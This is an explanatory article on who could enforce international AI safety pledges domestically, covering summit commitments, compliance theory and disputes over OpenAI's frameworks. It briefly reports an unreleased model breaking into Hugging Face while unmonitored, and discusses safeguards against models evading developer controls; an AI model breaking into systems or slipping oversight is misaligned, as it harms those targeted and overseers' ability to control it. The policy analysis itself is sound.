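# Who could enforce international AI safety commitments at home

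## International AI pledges and the idea of domestic enforcement

Domestic enforcement of international artificial intelligence (AI) safety commitments means using pressure from within a country to make a government or company keep a safety promise it has made internationally. Since 2023, governments and the developers of the most capable AI systems have made a series of such promises, most of them at summits hosted by a different country each time. No international body can punish anyone who breaks them. Other governments can complain or withhold cooperation, but any other pressure has to come from within the country, for example from a regulator, a parliamentary committee, a state prosecutor, an insurer, or an employee who objects to what the company is doing.

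A pledge here means any public international commitment on AI safety by a government or a developer, whether or not it is legally binding. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to study the risks of frontier AI together and to build "risk-based policies" at home. Four developers also agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).
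- Seoul, 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), of which the policy archive AGORA holds a copy. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which risks it tests for, what level of risk is intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February, MLex (2025) reported.
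- Seoul, 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU said they planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), along with a shorter declaration by ten countries and the EU in support of national AI safety institutes.
- Paris, February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement on open, inclusive and trustworthy AI, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. The US and the UK refused to sign, as Business Standard (2025) noted.
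- New Delhi, February 2026. The copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers, mostly countries, behind a set of voluntary initiatives. Frontier developers separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.
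- Washington and Shenzhen, September to November 2026. The US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November a US minister said that their leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.
- Proposed for 2027. The UK wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its presidency. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

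The declarations and ministerial statements are promises by governments. Developers made their own promises in the Bletchley testing agreement, the Seoul commitments and the two New Delhi commitments. The Manchester Compact would be an agreement between governments, although two of its four aims (openness and independent checks) depend on what developers do.

Campaigners cannot hold their own government to a pledge it declined to sign. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul, although its officials took part in the talks there, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The US and the UK signed every statement except the one from Paris.

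The companies in Seoul described their promises as voluntary, and none of the summit texts provides for an inspector, a court or a penalty. That is unlikely to change soon. The US and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, by Nolan's account, so an international enforcer could do little without their consent. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight. Donald Trump did much the same in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Brookings interpreted the American signature on the New Delhi Declaration as a sign that Washington may support cooperation as long as it stays voluntary.

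At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments' written statements were narrower than Xi's appeal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both versions, which closely match and provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term. A separate understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions became public on 20 November, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to the broadcaster CNBC, as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports.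 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Americans who want to hold their government to the understanding can cite little more than Bessent's interview.

Safety has also taken up less of the agenda with each summit. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to the spread and adoption of the technology at New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained to Nolan that delegates in New Delhi had discussed loss of control and national security risks "in the corridors" but left them out of the official outcome. The most specific safety promises on record are still those companies made in Seoul in 2024.

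### How a promise made abroad becomes useful at home

Long before AI was on any summit's agenda, political scientists were asking why governments keep agreements that nobody enforces. Simmons (1998) reviewed the main answers in *Compliance with International Agreements*. One is that domestic groups cite an international obligation when they try to change their government's policy. The obligation helps them persuade a wider public to oppose a breach, which makes the breach more damaging to the politicians responsible.

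Suppose a government has promised at a summit to have independent experts test powerful AI models, and two years later none have been tested. An opposition legislator no longer has to argue that testing is wise, because the minister has already agreed that it is. The legislator can cite the promise and demand an explanation, without needing a treaty or a court. Simmons gives an example from the 1992 environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro, where non-governmental organisations are said to have favoured a new Sustainable Development Commission even though it would have no formal power to punish anyone. The commission would give them a recognised occasion to compare what governments did with what they had said.

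A domestic enforcer is any actor inside a country that can detect a broken pledge, object to it or impose consequences for it. This deliberately broad definition includes a journalist who can only detect breaches and a prosecutor who can only act on breaches that others have found.

A pledge becomes much easier to enforce once a legislature or ministry writes it into domestic rules. Simmons cites the military handbooks of Britain and the United States. Both governments copied the international law of war into them, so an officer who obeys the handbook also obeys the treaty. The US-China understanding on military AI could in principle be written into domestic rules in the same way. But Simmons cautions that a country that absorbs an international rule easily might well have behaved that way without it.

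The same caution applies to the whole idea of domestic enforcement. Scholars of the realist school, who explain relations between states by power and interest, hold that governments mostly sign what they already intended to do, so a good record of compliance proves very little. Simmons found the studies that tried to show otherwise mostly unconvincing on cause and effect. The Seoul pledge raises a similar problem. The UK government's announcement said that developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so", so that part of the pledge required nothing new from a company that already had one. Compliance is more informative when it goes against a company's interests, such as when the company holds back a finished model because it is too dangerous while a rival releases its own.

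Three further differences make AI pledges harder to enforce than the agreements in Simmons's review. First, most of that research concerns explicit rules, often legal ones, and the conduct of states. Companies do not face voters, so any pressure on them has to come from customers, staff, investors, courts or regulators. It is an inference, not an established finding, that a voluntary corporate promise will generate such pressure. Second, no authority issues rulings on the summit pledges, so any accused party can say that it kept its word. The legal scholar Roger Fisher argued, in work that Simmons summarises, that defying a specific ruling damages a government more than breaking a general rule, because it can always dispute what a general rule requires. Third, domestic enforcement relies on groups that are free to organise and complain, so it should work better in democracies than elsewhere.

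Even successful enforcement secures only what the pledge requires. Simmons distinguishes compliance (behaviour that matches the rule) from effectiveness (whether the underlying problem shrinks). A developer could publish a safety framework on time, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model if the framework were weak enough.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Someone has to notice a breach before anyone can object to it. In a 1984 paper on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of noticing violations, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, an official body inspects a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In a fire alarm system, the official body sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions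 themselves, and it steps in when one of them reports a problem.

Critics at the time accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it ran so few patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms. Patrols use up legislators' time on conduct that harms nobody they represent. Alarms shift much of the work of searching to the people affected and reveal the violations they care about.

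Both methods have counterparts in AI. A government safety institute that tests models before release is an example of patrol oversight. Examples of alarm oversight include an employee telling a legislator that the company skipped a test and a watchdog group publishing a list of missing safety frameworks.

Alarms work only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong, which is harder with AI than with many older problems. People who live beside a polluted river see dead fish, but if a developer skips a test for whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, nobody outside the company may notice for years, and the people at risk don't know that they are. That argues for patrols, but patrols need a right to inspect, which they lacked in the early period of the summits. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research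 body, pointed out that year that the UK's safety institute could test a model only if the company agreed. It also cites a Politico report that, by late April, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing had yet to give the institute access before release.

### Four tests for an enforcer

Many actors would like AI pledges to be kept, but few can help enforce them. Later sections assess each candidate on the four criteria that distinguish those few: information, motive, leverage and independence.

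Information means being able to find out about a breach early enough for the discovery to matter. Anglers may be willing to sue a factory for poisoning their river, but they lack information if the factory discharges only at night and nobody samples the water.

An actor has a motive to enforce a pledge if it gains enough when the pledge is kept, or loses enough when it is broken, to justify the effort. If a government keeps a sugar tariff it promised to abolish, a shopper who pays a few pence more for sugar will not spend a week lobbying against it.

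The lever is the means of imposing a negative consequence, such as a lawsuit, a refusal of insurance cover, a resignation or a new law. A birdwatching club may have photographs of diggers draining a protected marsh but no lever if the courts deny it standing (the legal right to bring a case).

An enforcer is independent if it can act against whoever made the pledge without needing their permission or risking ruin. An accounting firm that earns most of its income from a single client is not independent of that client, however good its auditors are.

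An actor working alone must pass all four tests. The anglers have a motive, a court to go to and no ties to the factory, but they cannot prove their case without a water sample. A partner may be able to supply one, so an actor that fails one test can still be useful.

Who could enforce a pledge also depends on what it promises. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a company that signed in Seoul has published a safety framework, so almost every actor has the information needed to judge compliance with that promise. But hardly anyone outside the armed forces could tell whether a human took part in a particular military decision, so a legislator or journalist who can check the first promise may be unable to check the second.

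## Restating a pledge so that a breach can be detected

Nobody can enforce a pledge without first saying what would count as breaking it, and summit texts rarely make that clear. The remedy is to restate the pledge so that it specifies who has to act, what they have to do, by when, and what evidence would show that they had failed.

One promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul answers all four. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. A company that had published nothing by then had broken the promise. In AGORA's copy, the same sentence also commits the companies to develop and deploy frontier AI "responsibly". That promise has no date, and a company could answer almost any evidence of carelessness by saying it had used its judgement.

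### Sorting the eight Seoul commitments

The text lists eight numbered commitments, most of which contain several promises. Any member of the public can check some of these promises, but checking others requires access to the company's staff, test results or computers. In the table, "insider" means an employee or anyone else the company gives access to, such as a government tester.

| Commitment | Anyone can check | Only an insider can check | Too vague to breach |
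|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | – | Whether the company tested the model before deploying it, and how well | Assessments before and during training "as appropriate" |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close models come | Whether the framework has thresholds, with reasons and examples | Whether a model has crossed one | Input from governments "as appropriate" |
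| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Whether the framework explains this | – | – |
| IV. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and hold it back if safeguards fall short | Whether the framework describes the process | Whether the company held back a model that was too dangerous | – |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | – | – | The whole commitment, which has no amount or date |
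| VI. Adhere to I–V and assign people and resources | – | Whether the people and the budget exist | How much is "sufficient" |
| VII. Publish how I–VI work in practice | Whether the company has published anything | What it told its government in private | How much it may withhold as risky or commercially sensitive |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether the explanation exists | – | – |

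The public can check little beyond whether a document contains the right passages. A company can even satisfy commitment VIII by explaining that no outsiders take part.

The most important promise for safety, at the end of commitment IV, is that companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges how much risk remains after safeguards, so it could break this promise without outsiders noticing. A definition at the foot of the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

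Commitment VI is hard to check for a similar reason. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing who now assesses those risks.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments. A company that never consulted its government about thresholds can say that consultation would not have been appropriate. A legislator or journalist can therefore ask the company what it took the phrase to mean, for instance which training runs it assessed and why it left out the rest. The company's answer is a new, more specific statement that others can check later.

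### The ministers' promise on risk thresholds

Government promises also need to be restated so that a breach can be detected, including the plan by 27 countries and the EU in Seoul to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described this as a commitment to agree on the thresholds collectively. The UK government's announcement was more cautious, saying that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, civil society and academics, for discussion ahead of the French summit.

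The first three questions have reasonably clear answers. The opening paragraph of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the governments, the act is to develop proposals, and the deadline is February 2025. The question of evidence is harder. If no proposal appeared, each government could blame the other 26, and all of them could say they had stated only an ambition.

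A campaigner would do better to ask one government whether it drafted or submitted a proposal on AI risk thresholds before February 2025, and whether the public can see it. Ministers can either produce the document or not, so the answer can be checked. But the document would not prove that any country had adopted a threshold, because the deadline covered only proposals for discussion.

### What the compliance record measures

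*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive study of whether AI companies keep such promises. It examined an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, on subjects such as testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. The White House secured them from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the pledges' own words, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each company one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

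The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

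A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on weights hardly develop models. The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because the researchers accepted its own account and left out leaks and press reports. The 53% average therefore measures how much companies have publicly documented, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

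The White House text also shows why a restated pledge has to specify which models it covers. The version that companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not apply to a company's next model if that model was weaker than GPT-4. By September the wording had changed to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, published a tracker of how each company had followed through on the Seoul pledge. The group said in a press release of 19 February 2025 (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025) that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

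A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had done so. The 12 included Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project had marked down in February for falling short of the full promise. Comparing METR's list with the list of signatories shows that eight companies had no published framework ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Mistral also came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

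So two in five signatories had not kept the promise that is easiest to check. Some may have a defence, because the Seoul text applies only to frontier models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A company that trains no such models could argue that it didn't need to write a framework, but it would then have to explain why it signed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%.

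### How developers change a pledge after making it

The signatories in Seoul reserved the right to change their approach, provided that they published the change and their reasons. A signatory that rewrites its framework without disclosing the change therefore breaches the pledge, and anyone who keeps dated copies of the framework can detect it.

OpenAI openly rewrote its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. The change log records that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category with looser requirements. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (2026), to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and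 the EU. The Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law, so anyone accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise now has to establish which document contains it.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

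The Seoul text offers only partial protection against this. Companies promise to hold back dangerous models, but each sets its own thresholds, so a company that raises a threshold before its model reaches it still complies with the wording. A breach is easier to detect if a company deletes its promise to stop. Commitment IV still requires a process for developing and deploying a model further only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and anyone can check whether the new framework includes one.

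#### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A developer can also change a pledge by reinterpreting it and claiming that the new reading was the original meaning. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

The framework has a table that matches each level of danger with the safeguards it calls for. For High cybersecurity, the list includes safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale use inside the company. The list sets no further condition, but the column describing the danger refers to models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction.

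Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had to apply them only if a model had long-range autonomy as well as High cybersecurity capability, and that neither proxy tests nor its own experts had found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had already set out this reading in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In a note there, it called the framework's existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

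OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose, since the framework links the danger to autonomy. It fits the list of safeguards less well, and OpenAI explained it only on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

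The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for autonomy. The card also reports that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage attack test run by Irregular, a security company.

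OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have been required to have the safeguards even under its own reading. It could not have claimed to have them already, because it wrote in the system card that its internal monitoring, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report.

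Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the argument over wording could have legal consequences. The state attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The case suggests that any restated pledge should also specify what condition triggers the duty and who decides whether it has been met. OpenAI's pledge would then read: "OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards in place before it uses a model widely inside the company, if OpenAI's leadership judges that the model has High cybersecurity capability (and long-range autonomy)." The two sides disagree about the words in parentheses, but even if the Midas Project is right about them, OpenAI still makes the judgement.

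#### Astra and the promise to halt

A similar problem arose six months later at a higher level of danger. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level.

OpenAI slowed its model development by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It also introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It made these changes partly because an unreleased model had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had underestimated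 that model and so had not been monitoring it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These steps were expensive, so they are better evidence of good faith than publishing a document. But some Astra training continued under stricter security, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra*. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether "might have reached" was enough to trigger the promise, and on whether the stricter security already met the standard the framework required. To answer the second question, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had specified and when.

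## Who gains and who loses when a pledge is kept

A restated pledge still needs somebody who wants it kept. Keeping it usually costs some people money and protects others from harm. Its compliance constituency is the people who gain from compliance and can press for it. Those who pay for compliance may resist. The next step is to identify the members of each group and how much they have at stake.

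### Votes, information and acid rain

In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Sulphur from power stations and factories often falls as acid rain in another country, so each government had a reason to leave the expensive work to its neighbours. Cheating would not have been hard. Dai's *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007) explains that the international monitoring programme measured only total pollution and relied on governments to report their own cuts. Most countries still reported meeting the target, and some reported much larger cuts.

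A standard theory holds that states keep international commitments because others will stop cooperating if they don't, but that threat requires states to be able to tell reliably who has cheated. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai instead looked within each country for the reasons states comply. The book's chapter on compliance mechanisms points out that even when every government is tempted to let others do the work, some of each country's citizens lose from a breach while others gain.

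Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) turns this idea into a game-theoretic model. A government's compliance in the model depends on the electoral leverage of the domestic groups with a stake in the agreement, or how much they can help or hurt the government at an election. It also depends on their informational status, or how much they know about what the government is doing.

Suppose a government can keep its promise to cut sulphur emissions only by making power stations fit expensive filters. If forest owners live in marginal constituencies and know that acid rain is killing their trees, the government has good reason to order the filters. If they live in safe seats, or blame drought, it will probably side with the power companies, which know what the filters would cost them. An international body can change the outcome without punishing anyone, by publishing pollution figures that show forest owners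 who is responsible for the damage.

West Germany and Britain, the two largest sulphur dioxide polluters in Western Europe, fit this pattern. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), reports of widespread forest damage had made West Germany increasingly determined to act, while British officials did not believe acidification was a serious problem in Britain and refused to introduce new controls. Britain then stayed out of the 1985 agreement.

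Dai uses acid rain to illustrate the model, but the case is weak evidence for it. Governments reported their own success, and critics later complained that the promised cuts were too small to help the environment much. In early 1983, West Germany was already preparing regulations to cut its emissions by a third by 1995 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). Its damaged forests may well explain why it complied, but it had chosen its policy two years before it signed.

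Elections do not always make governments more likely to keep a pledge. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, shows that they make politicians more responsive to whichever group has more leverage and better information, which may be the group that wants the pledge broken. The freedom to organise and complain helps companies as well as campaigners. AI developers know far more than voters about what a safety pledge costs and whether anyone is keeping it.

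Companies do not face voters, so Dai's model applies to the Seoul signatories only indirectly, when voters push a government to make a developer keep its pledge.

### Why large groups rarely press for what they want

Voters who would all benefit if a promise were kept may still do nothing to enforce it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for a goal they share. Each member knows that their own effort would make no noticeable difference and that they will benefit anyway if the others succeed.

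The problem grows with the size of the group. According to Olson's entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008), a member who acts alone receives a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Olson identified two ways a group can overcome this: it can be small enough for its members to bargain with each other, or it can have "selective incentives", which reward or punish people individually according to whether they contribute. A union that controls who gets a job has such an incentive, as does a farm organisation that deducts its dues from the rebates farmers receive from a cooperative.

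Groups with neither advantage tend to suffer in silence. Olson's examples include taxpayers, consumers, migrant farm workers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace". People who would be safer if AI developers kept their promises are in much the same position.

Olson accepted that such people might vote. Samuel Johnson had said that the eighteenth-century English would not give twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would choose them by twenty to one if a vote were enough. Someone who would never join an AI safety group might likewise vote for a candidate who promised to enforce the pledges. But elections cover many issues, so AI would have to matter more to that voter than taxes or hospitals.

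A footnote in Olson's book suggests another exception. Members of utopian movements expect a benefit so large, perhaps infinite, that even a tiny share could be worth more than their contribution. The same reasoning would apply to people who believe AI could end humanity. Olson doubted this was the best way to understand such movements and preferred mainly psychological explanations.

The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputed the claim that large groups are harder to organise. She argued that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that a theory that conflicts with the empirical research is probably wrong. If only one American in 100,000 cared enough about AI risk to campaign, that would still be 3,400 people, enough to staff several organisations. Both arguments can be right if large groups produce some activists, but far fewer than the stakes would justify.

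### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He had outlined this scheme before he sent students to study US government agencies in the late 1970s, partly to test the theory that industries "capture" their regulators. The book that followed, *The Politics of Regulation*, develops the scheme more fully, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the book. The descriptions in the table follow Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), and the names come from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The AI examples are illustrative.

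| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: two organised sides fight and keep renegotiating. *Publishers and AI developers argue over payment for training data.* | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public against an organised opponent. *Developers must test models for catastrophic risks.* |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries shape the policy and avoid publicity. *Taxpayers subsidise a data centre.* | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise. *General taxation pays for AI lessons in schools.* |

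Pledges about catastrophic risk belong in the top right-hand cell, where industry does not always win. In the 1960s the US passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson thought such victories required a dramatic event, unusual leadership or sustained media attention. Politicians gain from publicising the issue, and they present it as a fight against an evil, preferably one they can link to a particular company. Pressure to keep an AI pledge would therefore tend to rise after a scandal and weaken as media coverage declined.

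When a company quietly skips a test it promised to run, the politics shift to client politics, in which a few benefit and many share the burden. The company keeps the savings, and everyone else shares the danger. The beneficiaries of client politics try to avoid attention, because it might lead the people who bear the burden to organise. Exposing the skipped test can therefore start a public fight.

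Gustavsson's main objection was that the classification depends on the starting point. Compared with no income tax, a high top rate takes from a few and gives to many. But Swedish politicians debating whether to lower an existing rate from 65% to 60% see the cut as benefiting a few at the expense of the majority. AI pledges have the same ambiguity. A testing promise is a new burden for a developer that has never tested anything, but one that already has a testing team loses little by keeping the promise and may resent a rival that drops it.

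### Opponents mobilise too

Publicity about a breach can help enforcement, but it also alerts the people who benefit from the breach. Stephen Chaudoin pointed out this second effect in his research on Kenya, *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions*.

In an early version of Chaudoin's model, as summarised by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, an international institution decides whether to announce that a government is breaking its commitments. A group that favours compliance and a group that opposes it then choose, at the same time, how hard to fight. The chance of compliance depends on the relative size of their efforts. The announcement makes the most difference when the two sides are about equally strong, because a dominant pro-compliance group does not need the help and a very weak one will probably lose even if it fights harder.

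Before Kenya's 2013 election, the International Criminal Court indicted two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over their roles on opposite sides of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The indictments gave the former enemies a common cause, and they ran together and won. In regions where Kenyatta had been very popular or very unpopular, the vote was close to earlier polls. Where his support had been moderate, he appears to have lost a considerable number of votes because of the indictments. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer describes how Kenya's government later fought the court through a coordinated campaign in national, regional and global forums.

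A reader of the blog objected that defenders of the status quo are usually well organised already, so publicity should help their opponents more. The blog's author replied that people have no reason to put their full effort into defending an arrangement that nobody is challenging. Either could be right about AI, depending on the country. Where developers already spend heavily on politics, they may have little more they can do, but they may also be so far ahead of their opponents that a summit declaration makes no difference.

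### Political prisoners, acid rain and AI catastrophe

The table applies the same four questions to three groups that international promises are supposed to protect.

| | Political prisoners and their families | People living with acid rain | People exposed to a possible AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | A few identifiable people with a great deal to lose | Forest owners, anglers and others in particular places | Potentially everyone, including people not yet born |
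| Do they know it? | Immediately | After a delay, when trees or fish die | Possibly not until the disaster |
| Can they organise? | Yes, unless the government stops them | Fairly easily, because the damage is local and visible | With difficulty, because few have a strong personal reason to start |
| Can they sue? | Yes, where courts are independent | Sometimes, but many chimneys contribute to the damage | Rarely, because they have no injury to show yet |

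Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that human rights treaties have an unusual advantage, because almost everyone who gains from them lives inside the country that signed. Other governments have little reason to punish a breach, so most of the pressure to comply has to come from those people. Simmons argues that their willingness to mobilise depends on how much they value the right, multiplied by their chance of winning it. Ratifying a treaty can raise both, because people learn that they have the right and gain a legal text to cite. Simmons found that ratification improved rights practices on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in a stable democracy already have most of these rights, and under a harsh autocracy they have little hope of winning them.

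Courts are particularly useful to small groups because a lawsuit needs only a few participants. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that certain interrogation methods violated the country's obligations under the UN convention against torture. A Russian court instructed other judges to put an international covenant above domestic law when prisoners challenged their detention. The AI summit texts give judges no comparable treaty to apply.

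Some victims cannot speak for themselves. Simmons notes that the campaign to ban child soldiers would never have started if it had depended on the political voice of children. Adults campaigned for them, and several countries now have official bodies that try to do the same for people not yet born. But unlike the campaigners against child soldiers, who could describe children who had already suffered, advocates for the possible victims of an AI disaster can only offer a forecast.

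Acid rain is the more hopeful comparison. The benefits of reducing it were widely spread, and many people did not know that it was harming them until researchers and journalists told them. West German policy changed once the damage to forests became known. The main difference is that acid rain harms forests gradually, which leaves time to react. An AI catastrophe might give no warning, or the warnings might be hard to connect to the larger danger.

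The type of victim also affects who does the monitoring. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it and whether their own government shares their interest. An exporter shut out of a foreign market notices at once, and its government can file a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Torture victims also know what has happened, but their government is responsible, and most human rights bodies do little more than collect governments' reports on themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international organisation carries out inspections because ordinary people cannot see what happens inside a foreign reactor.

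The same is true of a developer's laboratory, which strengthens the case for patrols. But Dai warns against copying nuclear inspections in areas where governments have different incentives. Most governments feared that nuclear weapons would spread to other countries, but a government that hopes its own developers will win a commercial race may be less keen to find out what they have skipped.

### An illustrative calculation

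Some invented figures show how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose AI creates a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost the United States $10 trillion, and that the risk disappears if five developers keep their pledges. The expected benefit of compliance is then $10 billion a year, or about $29 for each of 340 million people.

Suppose also that compliance costs each developer $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total. The country as a whole would gain if the pledges were kept, because the benefits are ten times the costs. But each developer has nearly seven million times as much at stake as each resident.

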